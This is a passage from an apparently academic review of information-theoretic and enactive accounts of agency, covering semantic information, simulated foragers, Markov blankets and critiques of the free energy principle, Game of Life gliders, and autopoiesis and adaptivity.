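The opposite mismatch appears in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* (Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues, 2022), which followed an artificial agent through its training. The agent moved on a five-by-five grid with food appearing in the corners, earning 10 points for reaching the food and losing 1 for each move. Ingel and colleagues split the information about the agent's next state into a part that only its present state supplies, a part that only the environment supplies,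 a part available from either, and a part that requires both. When uneaten food had a 4% chance of vanishing at each step, the best policy was to go after it every time. Once the agent had learned this policy, the part that only its own state supplied was zero, because the food's position was enough to predict where the agent would head next.

So an agent that pursued food without fail had no information of its own about what it would do next. Ingel and colleagues also had to decide what counted as the agent's state. Using its location gave results that were hard to interpret, so they used the set of corners it was heading for. They had therefore described the agent by its destination before the calculation began.

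The measure does track how far a system relies on its own memory. In another experiment, Ingel and colleagues rewarded an agent for reproducing a repeating pattern that they sometimes hid from it. The more often they hid the pattern, the larger the share of the information that came from the agent's own state. When the pattern was mostly hidden, agents with more information of their own also coped better with false observations. Albantakis asks whether a memory of the environment should count towards autonomy, since that memory came from the environment. The answer may not matter much for the question of goals, because a system can remember a pattern without wanting anything.

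Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, distinguish systems that respond only to their present input, systems with a memory but fixed rules for using it, and systems whose rules change as a result of their own activity. They hold that only systems of the third kind can be agents, though not all of them are. A riverbed arguably meets this condition, since the water running through it changes how it channels later water. How a system is classified also depends on how it is described. Kagan and colleagues list the "classical on/off" thermostat among the systems without memory and the "bang-bang" thermostat among those with it, although engineers use both names for a device that switches a heater fully on or fully off.

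### Semantic information

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, rank outcomes for a system by whether it continues to exist. Empowerment and informational autonomy provide no such ranking. Ordinary information theory measures what they call syntactic information, which is any statistical dependence between two things. Semantic information is the part of a system's information about its environment that affects the system's viability, or how well it keeps itself in existence.

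Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted a definition of meaningful information that would work for a rock, a hurricane or a cell and would depend only on how the thing interacts with its surroundings from now on. Two older approaches don't provide this. An economist might give a trader a utility function and count any information that raises it as meaningful, but the economist has then supplied the goal. Some philosophers of biology appeal instead to natural selection. On their view, a frog's snap at a small black spot is about flies because such spots went together with flies in its ancestors' surroundings. This approach depends on the past and doesn't apply to anything that didn't evolve.

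They measure viability by the negative entropy of the system's state at some later time:

V = −H(X later) = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The probabilities describe a large collection of similar systems. V is close to zero if nearly all of them end up in a few states, and far below zero if they are scattered over many. The idea is that a living thing can survive in only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of its atoms. For the bacterium *E. coli*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that all possible arrangements outnumber the living ones by a factor of about 2 to the power of 46 million. If a collection of bacteria were scattered widely over those arrangements, almost all of them would be dead.

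They also derive an upper limit on the probability of survival at a given entropy. If a system has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, of which 2¹⁰⁰ are viable, and its entropy is 550 bits, then its probability of being in a viable state is at most about (1000 − 550)/(1000 − 100), or one half. However, low entropy is necessary but not sufficient for a high probability of survival. A thousand bacteria frozen in exactly the same dead state would have zero entropy, and so the highest possible viability by this measure.

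To find out whether information matters to viability, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble it and see what happens. Imagine a large collection of systems, each in its own environment. Scrambling deals the environments out again at random. The mix of systems stays the same, and so does the mix of environments, but a system's state no longer reveals anything about where it is:

p(x, y) → p(x) p(y)

Both collections then run forward under the same dynamics. The difference in their viability at the end is the viability value of the information:

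ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

Kolchinsky and Wolpert illustrate this with three cases. If someone swaps rocks between fields, the rocks are no more likely to have crumbled to dust a year later, so the information has almost no value to them. Like an organism, a hurricane needs a constant flow of energy, in its case from the warm sea to the cold air above. But hurricanes moved to other places with warm sea and cold air are in much the same condition an hour later, so their information has little value too. The third case is a bird that has hidden food around a forest and remembers where. If the bird is moved to an unfamiliar forest, its memories are useless and it is more likely to die within the year, so its information has high value.

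This approach distinguishes a system from its environment, even though mutual information is symmetrical, because the calculation uses the bird's viability and not the forest's. The definition doesn't require an inner model of the forest, so it is compatible with van Gelder and Chemero's view that a system can regulate its behaviour without representations.

The value shows that some of the information matters but not which part. Kolchinsky and Wolpert give the example of a system with 1,001 bits of information about its surroundings, of which one is about which of two places has food and the other thousand are irrelevant to its survival. To isolate the bit that matters, they scramble only some of the information, by treating certain states of the environment as identical. The optimal intervention is the partial scrambling that destroys the most information without changing the system's viability.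 The remaining information is semantic, because destroying any more of it would change the system's viability. In the example, only the bit about the food remains.

There can be more than one optimal intervention. For example, an animal may know of two equally good food sources but have time to visit only one. Knowing about either one is then enough, so which piece of knowledge counts as meaningful depends on which one the modeller scrambles.

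### A food-seeker and a food-avoider

Kolchinsky and Wolpert did the calculation for a simulated agent in a world of five places in a row. The food is equally likely to be in any of them, and the agent starts in the middle, at place 3, with a correct record of where the food is. It moves one place towards the food at each step, eats once it is within one place of it, and dies if it goes five steps without eating. They treat death as a single state with 100 bits of internal entropy, because there are many more ways of being dead than alive.

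With five equally likely places, the agent begins with log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of information about the food. If the food is at place 2, 3 or 4, the agent can already reach it from the middle, so it does just as well without distinguishing those places. It only needs to know whether the food is at place 1, one of the middle three places, or place 5, which have probabilities of one fifth, three fifths and one fifth. The semantic information is the entropy of this three-way distinction, 1.37 bits.

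The information is valuable because it prevents deaths. If the agent's record is unrelated to the food's location, the agent still eats whenever the food is in one of the middle three of the five places. When the food is at place 1, the agent reaches it only if its record is 1 or 2, so it starves three times out of five. The same is true of place 5. The food is at one of these two end places in two cases out of five, so the agent starves in 6 cases out of 25 overall. At 100 bits per death, this comes to 24 bits. The full model, which includes details such as food that can spoil, gives a value of about 22.1 bits.

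That is 9.5 times the 2.32 bits of information the agent had at the start. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use this ratio to compare the benefit of information with the minimum energy needed to acquire it. In their example, a hamburger is in one of two places. Finding out which one takes at least a few billionths of a trillionth of a joule at room temperature, whereas a system that guesses will miss a million joules of food half the time.

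They then changed one rule, so that the agent moves away from the recorded place until it reaches an edge of the world. Since its record is correct, it starves whenever the food is at either end. Scrambling the record now helps, because a wrong record sometimes sends the agent towards the food, so the value of its information is negative, about −13.7 bits. But the agent still has 2.32 bits of information, and the same 1.37 bits of it are semantic, because the same three-way distinction determines whether it eats or starves.

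The amount of semantic information alone is therefore not enough to distinguish seeking from avoiding. It includes bits that affect viability in either direction, and the sign of the value shows which. Kolchinsky and Wolpert consider it an advantage that the value can be negative, since philosophers have long held that meaningful information must be able to mislead. They compare the food-avoider to a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it.

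Beer's circle-catching agent made mistakes only relative to a scoring rule, but the food-avoider starves however anyone scores it. The sign of the value still shows only how the agent's use of information affects its survival, and survival isn't necessarily its goal. The avoider retreats from food as reliably as the seeker approaches it, so we could equally well say that it succeeds at avoiding food and dies as a result. A honeybee that stings a bear uses its information about the bear in a way that kills the bee, and few biologists would call this a malfunction. Calling the avoider mistaken assumes that its goal is to keep existing, and whether existence can supply such a norm is a separate dispute.

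### Foragers with noisy sensors

The food-seeker has all its information at the start, but a bacterium keeps gathering more as it swims. To study information gathered this way, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble the transfer entropy from the environment to the system. They keep the starting conditions the same but change the system's response rule so that its next state no longer depends on its surroundings. They call the part of the transfer entropy that affects viability observed semantic information, to distinguish it from the stored semantic information that the food-caching bird has.

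*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applies this to a simulated forager and measures viability by the forager's expected lifetime instead of by entropy. The forager moves across a flat world at constant speed and burns fuel at a constant rate. Food items appear at random places and decay. When an item comes within a detection radius R, the forager turns towards it and keeps that heading until any food item comes within a smaller collection radius r.

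Sowinski and colleagues added noise to the direction in which the forager turned. At noise level η, the error could be up to 180η degrees to either side, so η = 0 meant perfect aim and η = 1 a completely random direction. Each detection gave the forager log₂(1/η) bits of information. They ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 200 noise levels, starting each forager with half a tank of fuel.

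Up to a certain level, noise barely shortened the foragers' lives. Beyond it, expected lifetime fell steeply. Sowinski and colleagues derived the threshold from geometry:

η = (1/π) arcsin(r/R)

A forager that aims slightly to one side of the food still collects it if its path passes within r of the food. If r is half of R, for instance, the forager can be off by up to 30 degrees and still collect an item at the edge of its detection range. The threshold is then one sixth, which corresponds to log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits per detection. A perfect sensor supplies infinitely many bits, because it specifies an exact direction, but the bits beyond 2.58 save the forager only a small detour.

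The threshold depends on the two radii but not on the forager's speed or how fast it burns fuel. It also didn't change when Sowinski and colleagues used other ways of searching, including a random walk and a movement pattern modelled on real animals, or when they replaced the average lifetime with another measure, such as the median. An extra bit of information lengthens the forager's life most near the threshold, and Sowinski and colleagues suggest that this might help explain how systems first become autonomous agents.

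The experiment shows that researchers can calculate semantic information for a system more complicated than five places in a row, although Sowinski and colleagues had to simplify, for example by considering only the nearest item of food. The experiment is weaker evidence that semantic information identifies agents. They built the forager to turn towards food, so they already knew that it pursued food, and they left comparing hurricanes with cells for later work.

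Another of their results suggests that a forager can pursue food without having any semantic information. A forager with a completely random sensor still runs into some food by luck. If it moves fast enough, or food is plentiful enough, it gains energy this way as quickly as it burns it and becomes practically immortal. A forager with a perfect sensor in the same surroundings still turns towards every item it detects, but none of its information is semantic, because scrambling its sensor wouldn't hurt its survival. In a poorer world, the same forager following the same rule would have plenty of semantic information.

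### What the modeller has to choose

A modeller must first choose the boundary between the system and its environment, how far ahead to look, and which states both might start in. Each choice can change the result. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that a sensible timescale for humans lies somewhere between a tenth of a second, about the fastest anyone can react, and a hundred years. In their hurricane example, information has little value over one hour when all the possible surroundings are warm seas. Over several days, with dry land among the possible surroundings, some of the scrambled hurricanes would end up over land and weaken, so the information might be valuable.

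The boundary between system and environment matters in the same way. Some people with diabetes wear an "artificial pancreas", which measures their blood sugar and delivers insulin. The measurements that keep the person alive are the environment's information about the person if the device is counted as part of the environment, but the system's information about itself if the device is counted as part of the system.

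The modeller also chooses the measure of viability. Sowinski and colleagues describe viability as defined from within the system, in contrast to a utility function imposed from outside. But Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist picks the viability function. They defend this choice on the grounds that the function applies to any physical system and that an agent almost always has to exist to achieve anything else. The honeybee is an exception. They hope that someone will eventually derive the function from the dynamics, perhaps from the attractors of the system and environment together.

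To avoid choosing the boundary, timescale and starting conditions arbitrarily, Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose picking the ones that maximize semantic information. A computer could in principle search through every way of dividing up a physical world and report the divisions and timescales at which information matters most to a system's survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a large amount of semantic information, so this search would find agents without anyone having to identify them in advance.

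They leave open which quantity to maximise, and the choice affects which of the two simulated agents qualifies as an agent. The food-avoider is as much an agent as the food-seeker when measured by the amount of semantic information. But the seeker scores 22.1 and the avoider −13.7 when measured by value, so only the seeker looks like an agent on that measure.

Maximising the value over starting conditions can also make the avoider count as an agent that finds food. Suppose its record starts at 5 when the food is at place 1, and at 1 when the food is at place 5. The avoider still moves away from the recorded place, which now takes it straight to the food. Its information therefore has a positive value, and the proposed search would rank these starting conditions above the original ones. The avoider would then be classified as correctly reading a reversed signal, although it follows the same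 rule that made it starve under the original conditions.

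## Statistical boundaries and the free energy principle

Finding agents by Kolchinsky and Wolpert's method requires computing how scrambling information affects survival for every possible boundary. It would be simpler if we could identify the boundary from the system's own statistics. The inside of a bacterium and the water around it affect each other through the cell's membrane, so perhaps the state of the membrane accounts for all the statistical dependence between them. The neuroscientist Karl Friston has built a general theory of life and mind on this idea.

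### Markov blankets

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside and the outside of a system statistically independent. With μ for the internal states, η for the external states and b for the blanket:

p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b)

Suppose the weather outside a greenhouse is equally likely to be warm or cold. The glass matches the weather nine times out of ten, and the air inside matches the glass nine times out of ten. The weather and the indoor air then agree 82% of the time, so each carries 0.32 bits of information about the other. The glass is a Markov blanket between them because someone who already knows the state of the glass learns nothing more about the indoor air from the weather.

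Statisticians first used the term "Markov blanket" when describing networks of variables in which influence never runs in a loop. Friston applied it to organisms, which affect the things that affect them, and divided the blanket into a sensory part and an active part. The internal states don't directly affect the sensory part, and the external states don't directly affect the active part. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2020) gives the example of a bacterium, in which the membrane is the sensory part and the protein filaments just beneath it are the active part.

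### From lasting to inferring

According to Friston's free energy principle, anything that lasts and has a Markov blanket behaves as if it were inferring what lies outside it. The argument starts with a system whose state x changes according to a rule f plus random fluctuations. Friston and colleagues assume it has reached a steady state, in which the probability p(x) of finding it in each state no longer changes. The surprisal of a state is a purely statistical quantity, −ln p(x), which is high for states the system rarely occupies.

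They then rewrite the rule in terms of surprisal:

f(x) = (Q − Γ) ∇(−ln p(x))

The symbol ∇ stands for the slope of the surprisal, and Γ is the strength of the fluctuations. The Γ term pushes the system towards less surprising states, which stops the fluctuations from scattering it. The Q term circulates the system among equally surprising states.

The marble in syrup from Section 1 shows how little this rewriting requires. If the marble is subject to random knocks of strength Γ, its position follows a bell curve centred on 18 centimetres with variance Γ. The surprisal is (x − 18)²/2Γ plus a constant, and its slope is (x − 18)/Γ. Multiplying the slope by −Γ gives −(x − 18), the equation we started with. The marble therefore reduces its surprisal just by sliding back to the bottom of the bowl.

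Friston and colleagues define a thing as something that has a Markov blanket, and require that certain links be absent from the Q term. The internal and active states then change in a way that depends only on themselves and the sensory states, and on average they move towards lower surprisal.

Each state of the blanket goes with an average internal state and with a probability distribution over external states. Suppose that whenever a cell's membrane is cold, its chemistry averages a certain value and the water outside is cold 80% of the time. We can then read that chemistry as encoding a belief that the water is probably cold. Variational free energy combines surprisal with the quality of such beliefs:

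F = surprisal + D[q(η) ‖ p(η | b)]

Here q is the distribution that the internal states encode, and D measures how far q is from the correct distribution. D is never negative, so F is never less than the surprisal. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) notes that F is not a physical energy, despite its name. Statisticians minimise F as a practical way to approximate Bayesian inference, the updating of probabilities in the light of evidence. If D stays constant, a system that reduces its surprisal also reduces F, so it appears to work out what causes its sensations and act to keep them within their usual range.

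### Where the goal enters

Friston and colleagues refer to "the goal states encoded by the steady-state density". On this reading, a system's goals are the states it usually occupies. The goal of a marble in a bowl is to be at the bottom, and the goal of a heated room that usually stays at 18 degrees is 18 degrees, even if someone set the thermostat to 20.

Defining a system's goals as its probable states allows for brief failures but not lasting ones. A disturbance can push a system into an improbable state, from which it then returns. But if the system keeps ending up in a state, that state becomes probable and so counts as a goal. Someone with chronic insomnia is awake at three in the morning most nights, so being awake then is a probable state for them, even though it isn't their goal.

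Active inference, the branch of the theory that builds models of behaviour, handles goals differently. The modeller writes down in advance which observations the agent should expect. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls this a goal distribution, g, and gives the formula that scores each policy, with lower scores being better:

score = expected value of −log g(observations) − information the agent expects to gain

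Levine's example is a creature whose distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C. Cold is surprising to it, so it puts on a coat. If g assigns warmth a probability of 0.9 and cold 0.1, warmth has a surprise of 0.15 bits and cold 3.3 bits. Swapping the two probabilities would make the same creature take its coat off.

The creature can now fail persistently, because its expectations can differ from what happens to it. But the modeller supplied those expectations. Levine also shows that any bounded utility function over observations can be rewritten as a goal distribution, so the mathematics can represent every such goal and gives no reason to prefer one. If we replaced the goal distribution g with the agent's own predictions, the agent would do best to find a dark, quiet room and stay there.

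### Boundaries without blankets

When two systems interact only through a third, the third's present state is not always a Markov blanket between them. For example, two prisoners might communicate only by passing notes through a guard who forgets each note after delivering it. Knowing which note the guard is holding now doesn't make the prisoners' thoughts independent, because both remember earlier notes.

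Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, proved that the same problem affects Friston's original argument from 2013. In that argument, a blanket meant an absence of direct influence between inside and outside, whereas in later versions it meant conditional independence in the steady state. Biehl and colleagues constructed systems that have either property without the other. In one system of four variables, the external and internal variables never affect each other directly, but their correlation is still about 0.15 given the values of the sensory and active variables.

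Biehl and colleagues also found a gap in the argument from dynamics to belief. Friston had argued that because the slope of D must be zero, D must be at its minimum, and so the encoded belief must be correct. But if the slope is zero everywhere, D is constant, and that constant can have any value. They gave examples in which the supposed belief is arbitrarily far from the correct distribution, and others in which no suitable belief exists.

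Friston and colleagues replied that some of these observations were correct but none undermined the principle. They said it applies only to systems that meet both blanket conditions, and admitted that the early papers hadn't made this explicit. They also argued that the size of D doesn't matter as long as it is constant, because the slopes are then the same, but conceded that nothing guarantees this. Finally, they said the beliefs belong to the average internal state for a given blanket state, not to the internal state at any moment. Neuroscientists similarly average many brain responses to the same stimulus.

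The reply keeps the mathematics valid by narrowing the claim. If a thing is by definition something with a blanket, the argument can no longer show that lasting systems have one. Friston and colleagues also write that the principle means only that we can always interpret systems as approximating inference, not that systems minimise free energy. In the 2021 version of their critique, Biehl and colleagues accept that their counterexamples don't apply to beliefs encoded by averages. But these averages depend only on the blanket, so they doubt that the beliefs belong to the inside of the system.

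### How many systems qualify

If the free energy principle covers only systems that meet its conditions, its scope depends on how common such systems are. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) studied systems whose parts affect one another weakly and linearly. They reasoned that if the conditions fail even in these systems, they are unlikely to hold in living things.

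When Aguilera and colleagues kept only the largest effects of the coupling, the blanket condition held. When they included the next largest, it failed for most systems with separate sensory and active parts, except where the parameters cancelled or the parts were specially arranged, as in a one-way circle. The requirement on the Q term was even more restrictive, because it forced influences between neighbouring parts to be symmetrical, so that the environment affected the sensors exactly as much as the sensors affected the environment. Aguilera and colleagues consider this a poor description of organisms, which depend on affecting their surroundings differently from how their surroundings affect them.

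Biehl and colleagues had noticed a related oddity. Under some versions of the conditions, the parts form a chain:

external – sensory – active – internal

Information about the outside world then reaches the interior only through the "active" states, and the interior affects the world only through the "sensory" ones. Friston and colleagues reply that this arrangement may be common where influences are short-range, as in a simple cell, and that the general theory also allows other arrangements.

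Aguilera and colleagues also asked whether the principle is informative about the systems that do qualify. They compared the average change it describes with how the most likely external state actually changed, and the two differed even in simple cases. In the weakly coupled case, they matched only if there were no fluctuations and the agent observed its environment without affecting it, which rules out the action that the theory is meant to explain.

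*Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (Ramstead and Sakthivadivel, 2022), a response to Aguilera and colleagues, accepts that they found an ambiguity in the equations but says they misinterpreted how surprisal and free energy are related. It also credits their critique with improving the theory. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), a doctoral thesis by a mathematician who had worked with Friston, describes the earlier form of the principle as a physicist's intuition that still lacked rigorous foundations.

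### The governor as an inference machine

Van Gelder used the Watt governor as an example of regulation without representation. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, describe the same machine as performing inference. They treat it as an agent that senses the angle ψ of its arms and has a belief μ about the hidden state of the engine. It expects that state to return to a value ψ₀ at a rate α. Apart from a constant, its free energy is:

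F = ½[π₁(ψ − μ)² + π₂(μ′ + α(μ − ψ₀))²]

The two π terms are the agent's confidence in its senses and in its expectations, and μ′ is the expected rate of change. Perception adjusts μ to reduce F, and action adjusts the engine through the steam valve. Baltieri and colleagues then assume that α is very large, which forces μ to equal ψ₀ almost immediately. Only action can reduce the remaining error:

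rate of action = −constant × (ψ − ψ₀)

They choose the constant to match the engine's inertia and linkage, which gives the standard engineering equation for the engine's speed near equilibrium.

The governor's supposed belief therefore doesn't respond to evidence. It stays at ψ₀ while the engine changes until the arms reach that angle, so ψ₀ acts as the goal. But ψ₀ depends on the engine's load. For the governor described in Section 2, a load 44% heavier lowers ψ₀ from about 60 degrees to about 44, and the spindle settles at fifty turns a minute instead of sixty. The mill owner would complain about the slower engine, but under the inferential description the governor has reached its goal exactly, because ψ₀ changed with the load.

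This is better evidence that the principle is permissive than that governors infer anything. Baltieri and colleagues started with a known equation and chose assumptions that would recover it. We can do the same for the marble by supposing that it expects to be at 18 centimetres and acts on the difference between that and its actual position. Baltieri and colleagues also remark that one could equally treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment.

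Baltieri and colleagues draw much the same conclusion. They worry that virtually any system can be described as minimising prediction error, and they call it a category mistake to look for the model inside the governor. The uncertainties in the equations belong to an observer, since the governor contains only metal parts and steam. They still find the mathematics useful for connecting control theory, statistics and the study of behaviour. If the principle is a general language like mechanics, the fact that it applies to everything is a problem only when someone uses it to distinguish agents from other things.

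*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) offers a way to draw the distinction. The governor *is* a model of its environment from an outsider's point of view, whereas a brain may *have* a model that it uses to predict its sensations. The paper adds that we should credit a system with having a model if doing so yields new, testable predictions. That standard seems reasonable, but the evidence would have to come from experiments on the system's inner workings rather than from the presence of a Markov blanket.

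The paper replied to Bruineberg and colleagues, who in 2022 objected to treating blankets as physical boundaries. In statistics, a blanket belongs to a model, and a modeller who picks different variables may find a different one. Some philosophers had used blankets to argue about where a mind ends and the world begins. Bruineberg and colleagues held that this confuses a tool for describing systems with a part of those systems, and that identifying a real boundary requires further assumptions about what physically influences what.

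### Growth, flames and dividing spots

Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer raised a different problem in *Laying down a forking path* (2022). They take the enactive view that organisms produce themselves. A cell builds its own membrane, whereas a Markov blanket only has to have the right correlations. They also argue that a fixed steady state can't capture the history of a living thing, because an organism can change the variables and laws that describe it as well as its state. A tadpole that becomes a frog gains legs and lungs, and states that were typical of the tadpole would kill the frog. A defender could describe the whole life cycle as one steady state, but that description fits many generations of frogs better than it fits any single frog.

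Defenders of the principle have tried to deal with changing boundaries. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) attributes many of the criticisms to the earlier literature's focus on static blankets. It proposes blankets that can move and exchange matter with their surroundings, so that flames and organisms are no longer counterexamples. This would help to track a tadpole as it swims, but it is less clear whether it would help with a tadpole that grows lungs, since new variables are a bigger change than a moving boundary. Being able to track a flame also doesn't give us a reason to call it an agent.

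*Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* (Pearson, October 2026) reported a direct test. The spots form in a simulation of two chemicals, one of which makes more of itself by consuming the other. They grow, divide, compete for the chemical they consume, and die, so they look like good candidates for having blankets. Pearson measured the concentration inside each spot and in a ring around it, and used the net flow of chemicals across the spot's edge as the blanket.

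The inside and outside shared about 0.11 bits of information when the flow was ignored. For a given flow they shared 0.19 bits, so the supposed blanket made them 73% more dependent. According to Pearson, this is because the flow depends on the difference between the two concentrations. If we know the difference between two numbers, learning one of them tells us the other. Using the concentrations at the edge as the blanket instead of the flow reduced the dependence by only about a fifth.

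A band of the surrounding chemicals about as thick as a spot's radius did work as a blanket, leaving less than 0.01 bits. But Pearson also drew discs of the same size where there were no spots, and an even thinner band screened those. The screening therefore comes from how chemicals diffuse and doesn't distinguish the spots from other regions. Pearson also calculated a free energy that rose before each division and fell afterwards, as the theory's supporters might hope. But Pearson pointed out that the calculation works equally well whether or not a spot infers anything.

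Pearson tested one simulated system without random fluctuations. The test used simple summaries of the inside and outside, so other variables might give a thin blanket. It still shows that something can look and reproduce like an organism without having a blanket at its visible edge. The wider dispute over the free energy principle remains open. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* still presents the principle as a prominent theory of self-organisation, while *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) says that criticism of it centres on its generality.

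### Individuals that carry their own future

In *The Information Theory of Individuality*, Krakauer and colleagues look for boundaries over time, proposing that an individual is a collection of parts that carries information from its past into its future. A researcher would start with many measurements, such as the concentrations of chemicals in a pond, group them in different ways and keep the groupings that predict their own future. Krakauer and colleagues want visitors to another planet to be able to find its inhabitants this way, without knowing what kind of life to expect.

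The method doesn't require a membrane or even physical contact, so an ant colony can qualify as an individual, just as an ant can. Individuality comes in degrees, and individuals can contain other individuals, as cells contain organelles. A virus is a hard case because it relies on its host's machinery to reproduce, and Krakauer and colleagues suggest treating it as part of a larger, mixed individual.

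With S for the system and E for its environment, we can split the information that predicts the system's next state in two ways:

I(S next; S, E) = I(S next; S) + I(S next; E | S)

I(S next; S, E) = I(S next; E) + I(S next; S | E)

Three of these terms correspond to kinds of individual. An organismal individual scores highly on I(S next; S), the information it carries forward, including any that its environment also has. A colonial individual scores highly on I(S next; S | E), what its own state adds to a knowledge of the environment. An environmentally driven individual scores highly on I(S next; E | S), what the environment adds to a knowledge of the system. The first two measures are Bertschinger and colleagues' formulas for autonomy from Section 3, and three examples from that section show how the kinds come apart:

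| System | Organismal | Colonial | Environmentally driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour hand with 12 positions | 3.58 bits | 3.58 bits | 0 |
| Blind copying a slowly changing sky | 0.53 bits | 0 | 0.47 bits |
| Lamp with a randomly pressed button | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The hour hand scores highest on both measures of self-prediction, although Krakauer and colleagues hoped that individuality would be a sign of life. Their approach allows for intermediate cases better than a search for Markov blankets does, and it doesn't describe clocks as having beliefs. But a system's state can predict its future without the system trying to bring that future about.

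### Gliders

Some of these questions are easier to study in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives if two or three are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that changes shape and reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. The cells themselves stay in place, so if we choose a fixed set of them as the system, as the perception-action loop requires, the glider soon leaves it.

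*Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) follows such patterns as lineages, which are sequences of regions where each region determines the next to within a few bits. A lineage's contents can therefore change completely over time, as long as they change gradually. This criterion can't locate a simple pattern on its own, because a lineage can drift into empty space. It also can't separate exact copies, because the shapes of two identical gliders predict each other perfectly, just as each of the two lamps in Section 1 predicts the other.

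Doubrovinski therefore adds interventions. Altering one glider changes that glider's later shapes but not those of a distant copy. Doubrovinski proves that two systems can behave identically when left alone and still contain different individuals. Doubrovinski also proves that a square pattern splits into four separate individuals in another grid world, where each cell's next state depends on whether an odd or even number of its neighbours are on.

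Beer and Biehl ask what a pattern like this could do and perceive. Both represent a glider by its whole history, a list of which cells are alive or dead at each step. Under Biehl and Polani's definition of action (Section 3), a glider heading south-east acts if a glider heading south-west could have occupied the same block of cells in the same surroundings. The two gliders can differ both in which cells they occupy next and in which of those cells are alive. Agents defined by a fixed set of variables could differ only in the second way.

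Biehl and Polani define perception by taking all the entities that share a glider's past and comparing the surroundings they might meet. Two surroundings count as the same perception if they have the same effect on the probabilities of what the entity becomes. The glider needs no sensors for this. It perceives a nearby cluster of live cells if the cluster changes its future, even if it stops being a glider as a result.

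Neither definition gives the glider a goal. A glider that crashes into another pattern and disappears has acted and perceived as much as one that crosses the grid safely. Beer's earlier work on gliders, which drew on Maturana and Varela's theory of self-production, counted anything that kept the pattern going as an action. Biehl and Polani are stricter, requiring an action to depend on something the surroundings don't determine. Beer's definition distinguishes a crash from a safe crossing, but only because it uses the pattern's continued existence as the standard.

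## The enactive view that agents maintain themselves and regulate their coupling

Beer judged gliders by one standard, but someone else could have used another. Enactivists, who developed Maturana and Varela's biology into a theory of mind, argue that the standard for a living thing doesn't depend on an observer's choice. A bacterium stops existing unless it keeps rebuilding itself, so some outcomes are worse for it whether or not anybody is watching.

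The argument starts from autopoiesis, the self-production described in Section 2. *Life after Kant* (Weber and Varela, 2002) defines an autopoietic network as one that regenerates itself and makes itself a distinct unit in its surroundings. In a cell, metabolism makes the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the ingredients of metabolism close enough together to react. A car factory isn't autopoietic, because the cars it produces don't build the factory.

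Maturana concluded that such systems have no purposes. Weber and Varela drew the opposite conclusion from the same definition.

### From self-production to natural purposes

Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique of Judgement* (1790) that people can't make sense of an organism as a mere mechanism and have to think of it as a natural purpose. But he denied that we could know what lies behind this appearance. Many biologists since then have talked about organisms "as if" they had purposes while assuming that they are really mechanisms.

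Weber and Varela distinguish the appearance of external design, which Darwin explained by natural selection, from intrinsic purposes, which belong to the organism itself. Their case for intrinsic purposes relies on Hans Jonas's account of metabolism. Unlike a rock, which persists by keeping the same matter, an organism persists only by replacing its matter, and it dies if the exchange stops. It therefore has to achieve its own existence from moment to moment.

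From this they derive two purposes, which are to maintain the organism's own identity and to make sense of its surroundings, since these now contain things that help or threaten it. Their example is sucrose, which is only a molecule until a bacterium swims towards it and uses it to keep itself going. They call the physical surroundings the organism's environment, and the surroundings as they matter to the organism its world.

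A critic can accept everything about metabolism and still ask why a process that keeps itself going has the purpose of doing so. Weber and Varela answer partly by appealing to experience. They argue that we know from our own case what it is to strive to go on living, and that we can recognise the same striving in bacteria that swim away from a repellent. But this kind of recognition is unreliable. Barandiaran notes in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025) that people also see intentions in shapes that seem to chase each other on a screen, and that this tendency appears by twelve months of age.

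Later writers disagree about how much the argument achieved. Barrett asks whether it restores genuine purpose to biology or only explains the appearance of purpose in a more sophisticated way. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* argues more optimistically that purpose and mechanism can belong to the same causal network if we accept more than one kind of causation.

### Being alive and doing well

In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, Di Paolo (2005) argues that self-production alone does not account for meaning, because self-production is all-or-nothing, whereas things can be better or worse for an organism by degrees.

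Suppose a cell survives as long as the salt inside it stays between 2 and 8 units. One cell is steady at 5 units, and another is at 3 and losing one unit a minute. The second cell has about a minute to live, but for now it produces itself just as the first does. If self-production is all that matters, nothing is wrong with the second cell yet, and once it disintegrates, there will be no system left for anything to be bad for.

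Di Paolo calls the missing property adaptivity. An adaptive system responds differently to changes that move it towards the limits of what it can survive than to changes that move it away from them, and it counteracts the dangerous changes before it reaches those limits. The second cell would be adaptive if falling salt made it take in more. A cell that survived only because its walls were thick would be robust but not adaptive. For Di Paolo, an action is therefore a definite sequence in which the system senses a harmful trend, activates a mechanism that reverses it, and then switches the mechanism off.

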